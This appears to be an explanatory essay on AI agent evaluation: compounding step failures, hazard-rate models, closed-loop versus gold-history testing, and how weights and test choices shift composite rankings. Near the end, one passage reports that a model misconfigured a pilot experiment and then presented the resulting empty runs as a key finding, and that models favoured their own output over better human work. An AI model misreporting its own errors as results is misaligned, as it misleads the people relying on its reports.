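If agent A's single-skill score of 95% and agent B's 85% apply to each of the refund's four steps, multiplication predicts whole-task scores of 81% and 52%. In this invented example, their actual whole-task scores are 70% and 65%. The prediction ranks the agents correctly but puts the gap between them at 29 points instead of 5. Dependence between steps can't explain A's shortfall, because four steps that each fail 5% of the time can spoil at most 20% of the trials, which would leave A with at least 80%. Either the steps are harder in the whole task or the task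 needs an ability that nobody tested. B may have beaten its prediction because its failures tend to occur in the same trials or because it repairs some of them.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time-horizon data. In survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure, the hazard rate is the risk of failing at a given moment. If an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of work, measured by how long the work takes a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord pointed out that this pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of subtasks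 and failing any subtask meant failing the whole task.

Under a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter.

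In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing a new analysis of the data. That analysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and k describes how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6.

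The difference matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a k of 0.6 implies about 3 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. None of these curves can give the airline a dependable forecast of 99% success.

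A mix of easy and hard tasks could also make agents appear to become safer as they go. Suppose half of all tasks consist of steps with a 99% success rate and the other half of steps with an 80% success rate. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The average success rate is 51% for ten-step tasks and 41% for twenty-step tasks, but if all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, the twenty-step figure would be 51% squared, or 26%. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are of the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

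Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length that seems to show a falling hazard rate is equally compatible with rates that are constant or rising within each task. Running each task several times helps, because it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Using the repeated runs in METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, and signs of a rising one for several leading models. This result assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, which can't be confirmed from METR's data because no task in it comes in two lengths.

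### The same steps inside a longer task

In a controlled experiment that varied only task length, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine small or older models four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was one in which each extra step cut the success rate by the same proportion, as multiplying the success rates of individual steps would predict.

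Some predictions were far off despite the overall fit. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every trial with two or four links and in 87% of trials with eight. Squaring 87% predicts 76% success with sixteen links, but the model achieved only 13%. The individual figures are noisy, since a smaller Qwen model did better with sixteen links than with four, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

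Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of that fall may come from earlier mistakes carried forward. In the task of keeping account balances, for example, one wrong balance makes later ones wrong too.

Zhao ruled out that explanation by comparing accuracy on the steps that a short and a long task had in common. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplied the latest result by a number from one list and added a number from the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when the task continued to step 48.

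Three more experiments, each with new problems, gave the same result. One used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and compared 48 steps with 96. The model's success rate on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points.

The longer lists seem to have caused much of the drop. They accounted for most of it in Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level of the short task.

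Mittal blamed the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because agents' success fell faster when they saw a shortened history. But the shortened history left out some of the agents' own earlier work, which could lower success for other reasons. Mittal and Zhao still agree that a step can become harder because of what surrounds it. Both used artificial problems, and Zhao's involved no tools, so the size of the effect for a refund agent is unknown.

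### Better turns, failed workflows

*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for customer service. The study scored the same models in two ways at Dialpad, a business communications company. Gold-history evaluation, the method behind T-Eval, starts every decision from a correct record of the earlier steps. In closed-loop evaluation, the model continues from its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones.

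The researchers began with 130 customer-support workflows, each with a policy, a set of tools and one or more customer goals. Two copies of GPT-5 played the customer and the agent in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers kept the 1,027 that two other models both approved. They used most of these to fine-tune (further train) four small open models: Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They held back 84 conversations for testing, and 77 of them required tools. The 84 conversations contained 542 decisions, of which 376 were text replies and 166 tool calls.

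The researchers then scored each model before and after fine-tuning under five protocols. The first three rows of the table give averages for the four models.

| Protocol | History | What earns credit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | Correct record | Words shared with the reference reply | 24.8 | 49.2 |
| Turn success | Correct record | A judge model accepts the reply or tool call | 28.5% | 47.7% |
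| Strict tool check | Correct record | The function and arguments match the reference exactly | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Closed-loop replay | Model's own | The model reaches the end with no unresolved tool error | 0 of 77 for all four | 8, 3, 0 and 0 of 77 |
| Holistic judgment | Model's own | A judge model finds the goal met, with no tool error or policy violation | 0 of 77 for all four | 0 of 77 for all four |

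Turn success rose by 19 points, but the best model, the larger Qwen3, completed only 8 of the 77 workflows that needed tools, and the holistic judge passed none of them.

After fine-tuning, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 25.2 percentage points for text replies but only 5.9 points for tool calls. Since text replies made up 69% of the decisions, they accounted for about nine tenths of the rise in the average. Better replies alone would not help an airline's agent complete a task that requires issuing a refund.

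The results are weaker evidence against single-step testing than they first appear, because the turn success rates already implied that almost every workflow would fail. The median conversation had six decisions. Raising the average model's turn success rate to the sixth power gives an expected success rate for whole conversations of 0.05% before fine-tuning and 1.2% after it. A 47.7% turn success rate after fine-tuning therefore didn't mean that the models were halfway to doing the job.

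The study's method also made success unusually hard. During the replay, a tool call had to match the reference exactly, though a model could retry twice. On correct histories, the judge had accepted 23.7% of the fine-tuned models' tool decisions, almost three times as many as the exact matcher, so the replay probably rejected some reasonable calls. The customer's messages were also fixed in advance, so a model that asked a sensible but unexpected question might get an answer to a different one. The holistic judge graded these same replays, so both problems affected its scores too. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they tested only small models in a single domain, so the zeros are weak evidence about how larger agents would do with live customers.

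### Similar scores on single calls, different scores on long tasks

A skill score can be useful for ranking agents even if it overstates how often they succeed. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, report a case in which it failed at that as well. They trained three copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, with the same method on different collections of tool-use examples, then tested them on version 3 of BFCL:

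| Training data | Single-turn, curated | Single-turn, user-contributed | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthBench (1,240 examples) | 85.9 | 82.0 | 39.1 |
| ToolACE (about 10,000) | 85.9 | 82.8 | 24.1 |
| xLAM (about 60,000) | 89.3 | 79.2 | 21.2 |

The single-turn scores differ by a few points, and which model ranks first depends on the test. On multi-turn tasks, the first model scores nearly twice as high as the third, even though the third scored highest on the curated single calls. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the xLAM examples contain errors and that ToolACE gives too little practice with each tool. DepthBench also has an advantage for this purpose because about half of it consists of problems that require several calls.

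Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and other single-skill scores can predict failures that these two don't. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate reference solutions, scored 84.1 on curated single calls and 0.4 on multi-turn tasks. It also scored 0.8 on the irrelevance tests because it almost never declined to make a call. A tester who saw that score would not have expected the model to handle a conversation.

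DepthBench can also test how accuracy changes when each call depends on earlier ones. The model plans the whole chain in a single response, so it doesn't have to react to results. A copy of Qwen3-8B, rewarded in training only for correctly formatted, correct final answers, solved 94% of problems that needed one call. It solved 1% of those that needed two, although multiplying the success rates for individual calls predicts 89%.

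GPT-5, a much larger model, did better than multiplication predicts. It solved 90% of the one-call problems, which implies 59% for five calls, but it solved 95% of the five-call problems. Its score dropped to 60% on the six-call problems, which combined calls in more complicated ways. Models that scored 90% or more on single calls could therefore fail nearly all two-call problems or solve nearly all five-call problems. The models differed in whether they could pass the result of one call to the next, which single-call problems don't test.

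### One instruction or several

Web researchers had encountered this problem by 2023, when Furuta and colleagues built CompWoB, a benchmark that joins simple website tasks into longer sequences. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) studied it on phones in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*. Their benchmark, UI-NEXUS, contains instructions that combine several jobs, such as finding an address in a map app, saving it, starting navigation and changing the phone's sound settings.

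For some of these tasks, the researchers compared two ways of giving the instruction. In the first, the agent received the whole instruction at once. In the second, a person split it into self-contained subtasks and supplied any information that had to pass between them. Both involved much the same taps and typing, but in the second the agent didn't have to plan or keep track of progress.

| Agent | Whole instruction | Separate subtasks |
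|---|---|---|
| M3A | 57% | 80% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 34% | 46% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 31% | 46% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 11% | 60% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 3% | 6% |

All five agents did better on separate subtasks than on whole instructions, but some gained much more than others. UI-TARS ranked second when a person organised the work and fourth when it had to do so itself. Anyone choosing between UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent-v2 by their subtask scores would pick the agent that is a third as likely to complete the whole instruction.

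The recorded failures explain the reversal. UI-TARS had been trained intensively to operate apps but saw only a short history of screenshots. It often switched back and forth between two subtasks every few steps without finishing either. OS-Atlas often failed to notice that it had finished, and would turn a setting on and then off again. Other agents forgot part of the instruction. None of these mistakes shows up in a test where the agent has only one job and the test ends once that job is done.

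Software can supply some of the missing organisation. Guo and colleagues built a scheduler that splits instructions automatically and passes on the necessary information. On 50 tasks in apps such as calendars and expense trackers, it raised UI-TARS's success rate from 6% to 46% and M3A's from 50% to 74%. The scheduler relies on GPT-4o, so part of UI-TARS's gain comes from adding a stronger model. Skill scores therefore predict success on whole tasks better when the harness handles the planning. If the airline's harness always runs the lookup, fare rule, refund and confirmation in that order, the airline has more reason to trust its single-skill tests than if the model chose the order.

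### Testing the parts and the whole on the same cases

Most comparisons of skill scores with whole-task scores use different tasks for each, so a gap between the scores may only mean that one set of tasks was harder. A paired design avoids this by giving the same agent each part of a case and then the whole case.

*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) used such a design to test language models that choose a robot's next action from a fixed list. A combined instruction might ask the robot to inspect exactly two objects and exclude a third. The researchers also gave each model every condition as a separate instruction, with the same objects. Of the cases where a model followed every separate instruction, it also followed the combined one in 61% for Mistral-7B, 82% for GLM-5, 93% for OLMo-2-7B and 100% for Qwen2.5-7B.

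Qwen2.5-7B got the perfect score despite having the lowest overall accuracy on combined instructions, 64.5%. The score counted only cases where the model could follow each condition separately, and Qwen2.5-7B combined the conditions correctly in all of them, so its developers should work on the separate conditions. Mistral-7B already followed 98% of the separate instructions, so its developers should work on combining them. The benchmark has only 102 groups of combined instructions, and its task of choosing from a list is much simpler than handling a refund, but the same calculation would work for any agent.

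Researchers have also tried to express the difference as a single number. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATOM-Bench*, tested physical robots on separate skills, such as stacking objects or picking the one of the right colour, and on new tasks that combined them. They estimated how much of the failure came from combining the skills:

share = (average skill score − whole-task score) ÷ (1 − whole-task score)

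The share of failure attributed to combining skills is zero if the whole-task score is higher than the skill score. The best control model, Pi0.5, averaged 83.3% on the skills that the combined tasks required. With a single robot arm, it completed 15.8% of those tasks and scored 30.4% with partial credit, which is the score the formula uses. The researchers attributed 73.7% of its failure to combining skills.

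That figure is probably too high, because the formula ignores compounding. If three independent skills each succeed 83.3% of the time, all three will succeed together only 58% of the time. With all-or-nothing scores, the formula would attribute 60% of the resulting failures to combining the skills, even though no skill had become harder to use. Comparing the whole-task score with the product of the skill scores, instead of their average, would correct this.

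The airline could run a paired test on 100 refund cases. For each case, agent A would take the four steps separately, each from a correct record, and then do the whole job. Suppose A passes all four step tests in 82 cases, and completes the refund in 66 of those and 4 of the other 18. Its whole-task score is 70%, as before, but the paired results help the airline find out why A fails. In 16 cases, A passed every step test but failed the whole job, so engineers should read those transcripts for lost information, forgotten steps and bad planning. In 14 cases, A failed both a step test and the whole job, and better skills might be enough to fix those. In the remaining 4, A failed a step test but completed the refund, and may have repaired its own mistake.

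Each test needs several trials, since an agent can pass or fail by luck. If A had a 95% chance of passing each step in every case, it would fail about 19% of whole tasks, even in cases where it had just passed all four step tests. That is about 15 failures in 82, close to the 16 in the example. But with the same chances, A would also complete about 15 of the other 18 cases, and it completed 4. Repeating the trials would show whether A consistently fails the same cases.

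A further test would show more precisely where A goes wrong. The tester lets A work normally up to the fare decision, replaces its record with a correct one and lets it continue. If success rises sharply, earlier mistakes were the problem. If it doesn't, the tester can start A from the same record without the preceding conversation, as Zhao did with the second half of the arithmetic problems, to see whether the length of the conversation caused the failures.

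The paired studies above tested mostly small models, older phone agents and robot controllers. GLM-5 is much larger, but it only had to choose actions from a list. To settle the question for agents in general, researchers would need paired results from many agents, including the leading ones. They could then work out how skill scores relate to whole-task scores in some of the agents and use that relationship to predict the whole-task scores of the rest. The predictions would also need to be more accurate than ones based on general capability alone, because stronger models tend to score higher on both skill tests and whole tasks, even when the skills tested have little to do with the task.

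## How much do rankings depend on the weights?

Agent B beats agent A by 70.0 to 68.3 when the airline's three layers count equally. If the airline gives 50% of the weight to single skills, 30% to the whole task and 20% to the whole task with faults, A wins by 76.5 to 74.0. A sensible manager could defend either set of weights.

The airline can work out in advance when the order will flip. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three layers, A's lead over B is

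10w₁ + 5w₂ − 20w₃

If the airline splits the remaining weight evenly between the other two layers, B overtakes A when the fault layer's weight passes 27%. A wins if the fault layer's weight is below 20%, and B wins if it is above a third, however the airline divides the rest. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, B would win with 53% of them.

The airline can avoid this by returning to the expected success rate, which weights the fault layer by the share of refunds that run into a fault. B then wins if that share is above one in five, which the airline can check in its payment logs.

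### Nominal and effective weight

A component's nominal weight is its share in the formula, while its effective weight is the share of the differences between final scores that it causes. If a test has a weight of 40% but the agents' scores on it lie within 5 points of each other, it can separate their totals by at most 2 points. A test with a weight of 10% and a spread of 30 points can separate them by up to 3.

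When the components are unrelated, the effective weight of component i is

wᵢ²σᵢ² ÷ (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

where σ² is the variance of the scores on a component. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications cause 78% of the differences in the total, and teaching and administration cause 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the last two, but its own formula gives 11%.) The dean can correct this by rescaling the scores to the same variance.

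Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of correlation. Suppose the variances are now equal, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to both. The general formula is

effective weight = wᵢ × covariance of component i with the total ÷ variance of the total

The composite score gives publications 23% of the weight, and teaching and administration 39% each. Someone who scores well on teaching tends to score well on administration too, so the two scores move the total in the same direction. An airline that added a second test of how agents format payment requests would similarly increase the influence of formatting. This would happen even if it split the old weight between the two tests, provided the new test had a wider spread of scores.

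Paruolo and colleagues prefer to measure how much the total's variance would fall, on average, if one component were the same for everyone. Unlike an effective weight, this measure can never be negative, but the figures for correlated components can add up to more than 100%. They applied it to six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet fixing any one of the four components would have removed roughly 80% of the variance. The components were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In a sustainability index, two components had the same nominal weight, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other about a tenth.

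Choosing better weights may not help. For four of the five indices that researchers tried to correct, no set of positive weights would have given the components the importance that the designers announced.

### Six scores, fewer than two dimensions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how much the tests in AI benchmarks overlap. Their measure, effective dimensionality, starts from a table with a row for each test and a column for each model. They subtract each row's average, so that a test doesn't stand out just because it is easy. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining variation into independent patterns. If σᵢ² is the amount of variation in pattern i, then

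effective dimensionality = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² ÷ (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

The result is 1 if a single pattern explains everything and 4 if four patterns explain equal amounts. If one pattern explains 80% and another 20%, it is 1 ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, averaged scores on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, those scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average gave double weight to whatever they both measure.

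BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, scored 1.5 across 1,000 test items and 109 models. Its 20 categories fell into seven groups, and the simple tests in Python, Java and JavaScript behaved like one test. But the irrelevance tests built from users' requests correlated negatively with most other categories. An average over all the items can therefore look almost one-dimensional even though a small category, possibly the one an airline cares about, ranks models in a very different order.

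These figures are upper bounds because pass-or-fail data roughly doubles the estimate. They also depend on the models tested. An ability that every model has, or that none has, creates no variation and so adds no dimension.

With so much overlap, one might expect the weights to hardly matter. For first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they mattered a lot. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and compared each leader with the leader under equal weights, then repeated this with weights that strayed more or less from equal:

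| Random weights | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately different | 19% |
| Any set equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on one or two tests | 63% |

When all sets of weights were equally likely, 23 models ranked first under at least one set. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

The number of models probably explains much of this. The list has thousands, many of them variants of one another, so the best are close together and a small change can reorder them. The strongest models also differed from one another in more ways. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated the effective dimensionality in groups of 500. It fell to 1.40 among fairly strong models but was 2.52 at the top, where buyers are most likely to look.

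They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the weights do. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. When they kept only three benchmarks that overlapped little, five of the top ten remained. They also compared the ranking from every set of four benchmarks with the full ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. The best set scored 0.943 and the worst 0.764.

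The comparison isn't quite fair, since the paper reports no τ for the random weights, and removing a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The conclusion is still plausible, because changing the weights can't make up for a missing test.

The leaderboard covers models that anyone can download, so its figures may not hold for commercial agents. The mix of models can even change whether two scores are positively or negatively correlated. Scores on mathematics and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones. This is partly because large models beat small ones at nearly everything, which hides the trade-offs between models of similar size.

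Sha and Zhao proved that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no weighted sum of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with both. For ρ = −0.64 the limit is 0.42, so a composite of the two would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

### Seven shopkeepers in a stable order

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) gave nearly the opposite result. Seven models each ran a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days. Business performance, measured by the growth of the shop's net assets, counts for 70% of the score. Reliability, which covers shipping on time and handling returns, counts for 20%, and continuity, the share of working periods the agent attends, counts for 10%. The last three columns show the totals under three sets of weights.

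| Model | Business | Reliability | 70/20/10 | 50/40/10 | 100/0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
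| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol are the only models whose order depends on the weights. The top four models come in the same order on business and on reliability, and Muse Spark is last on both, so any positive weights would leave them where they are. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini once reliability has a little more than half the weight of business.

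Continuity can't affect the order because all seven models scored a perfect 1.000, so its 10% weight adds the same 0.1 to every total. Based on the averages in the table, the effective weights are about 87% for business, 13% for reliability and zero for continuity.

All three weightings count the 11 scenarios equally when averaging each model's score, but the scenarios could be weighted differently too. Opus 4.8 beat DeepSeek in four of them: the loss of a major supplier, a sudden fall in demand, a trade war, and several shocks at once. These four make up 36% of the average, and Opus would take first place if they made up more than 58%. A shop owner who mainly fears disruption could reasonably give them that much weight, just as an airline with an unreliable payment system could choose B.

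Rankings on two other agent benchmarks also changed little under different weights. *AgentPulse* (2026) ranks 50 agents by four factors, and changing any one weight by 10 percentage points moved no agent by more than one place. *BankerToolBench* (2026) grades investment-banking work against criteria weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. No model moved by more than one place when these weights were replaced with other scales, such as 1, 9, 25 and 100, or when the weight of each category was tripled in turn.

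A difference of one place in the ranking can still decide a purchase. Cutting the fault layer's weight from 33% to 23% is enough to put A ahead of B.

### When the weights matter

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two agents only if each beats the other on at least one component. Even then, closing a wide gap between their total scores requires a large change in the weights. *Dual Exam* (2026), a set of 1,088 tasks for agents that work with both images and text, illustrates both conditions. GPT 6 Astra led with 31.3, and the next four models scored between 19.8 and 20.7.

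Physical tasks, such as navigation, made up 48% of the score and scientific tasks 10%, simply because the benchmark contained more physical tasks. When the researchers weighted the four domains equally, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth place to second. It had the second-highest scientific score, and that domain's weight had risen from 10% to 25%. Astra, which had led by more than 10 points and had the best score in nine of the 15 task categories, stayed first.

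The middle places in a ranking are the most likely to change, even when the scores are random. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) compares 21 technical methods on three qualities. Its sensitivity test raised or lowered each score by up to one point out of ten and counted how often a method moved by more than one place. With randomly drawn scores, the first-placed method moved that far in about a third of the trials, the last-placed in 28–29%, and those in the middle in 70–78%. Methods in the middle move more often because they have close rivals on both sides. Chance alone would therefore tend to produce a ranking with a stable top and bottom.

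Models with close scores can also swap ranks when the weights stay the same and only the questions change. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored five benchmarks using questions that showed little sign of favouring one developer's family of models. The overall rankings stayed stable. But on four of the five benchmarks, models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped ranks more often than they did with matched random sets of questions.

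### When the tests change too

Publishers of an index often change its tests and weights together. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis put the gap at 26 points when it counted only open-weights models that people could already download.

Changes in the index's weights contributed little to the wider gap. The document test GDP.pdf counted for 10% in version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis's announcement of that version, and now counts for 5%. Every other test that stayed, or returned in a revised edition, kept its weight. The tests changed far more than the weights. The index dropped three tests with a combined weight of 25% and added two with a combined weight of 30%. Revised editions of older tests made up another 35%.

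Two models appear in both announcements, which helps separate the effect of new tests from that of new models. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in version 4.3 and 57 in version 5. GLM-5.3, an open-weights model, scored at least 42 in version 4.3, where it ranked above a sister model with that score. It scored 32 in version 5. The gap between the two models grew from at most 11 points to 25. Unless the developers altered the models in the meantime, the new tests caused the wider gap.

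The 12-point gap in version 5 is between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. New and revised tests account for nearly all of it:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

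The effects of the other five tests nearly cancel out. Kimi had the highest score of any model on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which version 4.3 already included.

The old tests may have been too easy to show how far apart the models were. The new ones may also happen to concentrate on work that the leading American laboratories train for. The totals fit both explanations, so the finding that the gap has quadrupled depends on the index's choice of tests as much as on the models.

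### The same order, different distances

A stable ranking doesn't guarantee that the distances between models are stable. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows how much this can matter to someone who uses the scores for further calculations. Zhu wanted to know how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling between January 2025 and July 2026. The study placed models on a capability scale, using item response theory and 4,605 benchmark scores, and matched them with posted prices. It then fitted the equation

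log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the extra amount buyers pay for more capability, and the month effects show how the price changes when capability is held constant.

Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the scale. Zhu flagged six of them because models of different ages performed differently on them than their overall capability would predict. One possible reason is that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of 496 models, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in prices changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu allowed for errors in the capability scores:

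| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |
| Shrink uncertain scores towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Average over many plausible scores | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |

Removing the benchmarks cut the rate by 0.51 log points under the first treatment and 0.40 under the second. Under the third, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the drop was only 0.17 log points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence for a large effect therefore depends on the treatment, and Zhu doesn't know which is correct.

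The change has the same cause in every row. The equation uses the distances between models, and without the six benchmarks a given distance on the scale went with a smaller difference in price. When Zhu ignored the errors, β fell by about half. An airline that only wants the better of two agents can rely on their order. To decide whether the better agent is worth a higher fee, the airline needs to know the size of the gap, which a correlation between rankings doesn't measure.

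### What a composite should publish

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models switch between reporting expert opinion and giving a view of their own when asked. They set a good example by recalculating the ranking under nine other scoring rules, including equal weights. The same four models ranked highest and the same two lowest under every rule that combined the measures. The order of the top three depended on the weights, and their margins of error overlapped, so Liu and Ren declined to name a winner.

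*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the safe control of robots, recommends publishing the separate scores, ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights, and flagging any system whose rank changes. Three sets can still miss a reversal. It is more informative to report the weight at which the leader changes, which takes one line of arithmetic for two agents. If readers know that B leads only when the fault layer counts for more than 27% of the total, with the rest split evenly, they can judge the result without accepting anyone else's weights.

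Designers should publish effective weights next to the nominal ones and recalculate the effective weights when they add new models. If every agent scores 100% on a component with a nominal weight of 10%, readers should know that the component currently has no effect on the ranking.

The total should be reported with its margin of error. If each of the airline's agents had 100 independent trials on each layer, the standard error of B's 1.7-point lead (how far chance typically moves it) would be about 3.5 points. More trials might therefore reverse the result even if everyone agreed on the weights.

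A ranking can also depend on which sessions the average includes. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, four sets of weights gave the same order when the average included every session, but second to fourth place changed when it left out sessions that had produced no measurable result. An airline testing an agent faces the same choice when a run crashes, and should state whether it counts the crash as a failure, repeats the run or leaves it out.

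After a revision, the publisher should score the same models under the old and new versions, then add the new tests one at a time. Readers could then see how much of a change, such as the wider open-weights gap, came from each test and how much from newer models.

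## Do composite scores predict performance in real work?

Buyers can test a composite score like any other forecast, by checking whether agents with higher scores do better work. If they do, the weights have some justification, even if nobody can explain why one test counts for 15%. A good explanation of the weights is little help if the score doesn't predict performance.

Testing whether composite scores predict performance in real work requires composite scores for a set of agents and a separate measure of how well the same agents work. Epoch AI has both, because it publishes a capability index and has tried models on its own staff's tasks.

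### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

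*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each model by the share of rubric items its work met, using the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%. The paper treats that as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models, including newer versions of those two. None met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates capability from many benchmark scores.

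The index results also differed from the task results in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index but the two did equally well on the tasks. Lee's figures in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* may explain this. When Lee compared the models, Astra led by 166 to 164 overall and had a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks require coding and data analysis but apparently little advanced mathematics, so part of Astra's lead may have come from mathematical ability that the tasks didn't need.

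Many of the failures were errors of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphics. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders. In the best result, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

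### How much can so few tasks show?

With only 11 tasks, as in the October round, one task can move the gap between two models by up to 9 points. How far chance can move it depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. If its standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error of the average gap is

25 ÷ √11 = 7.5

and a 17-point gap would be hard to put down to luck. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 10.6, and luck becomes a reasonable explanation. Giving each model a single attempt adds to the uncertainty.

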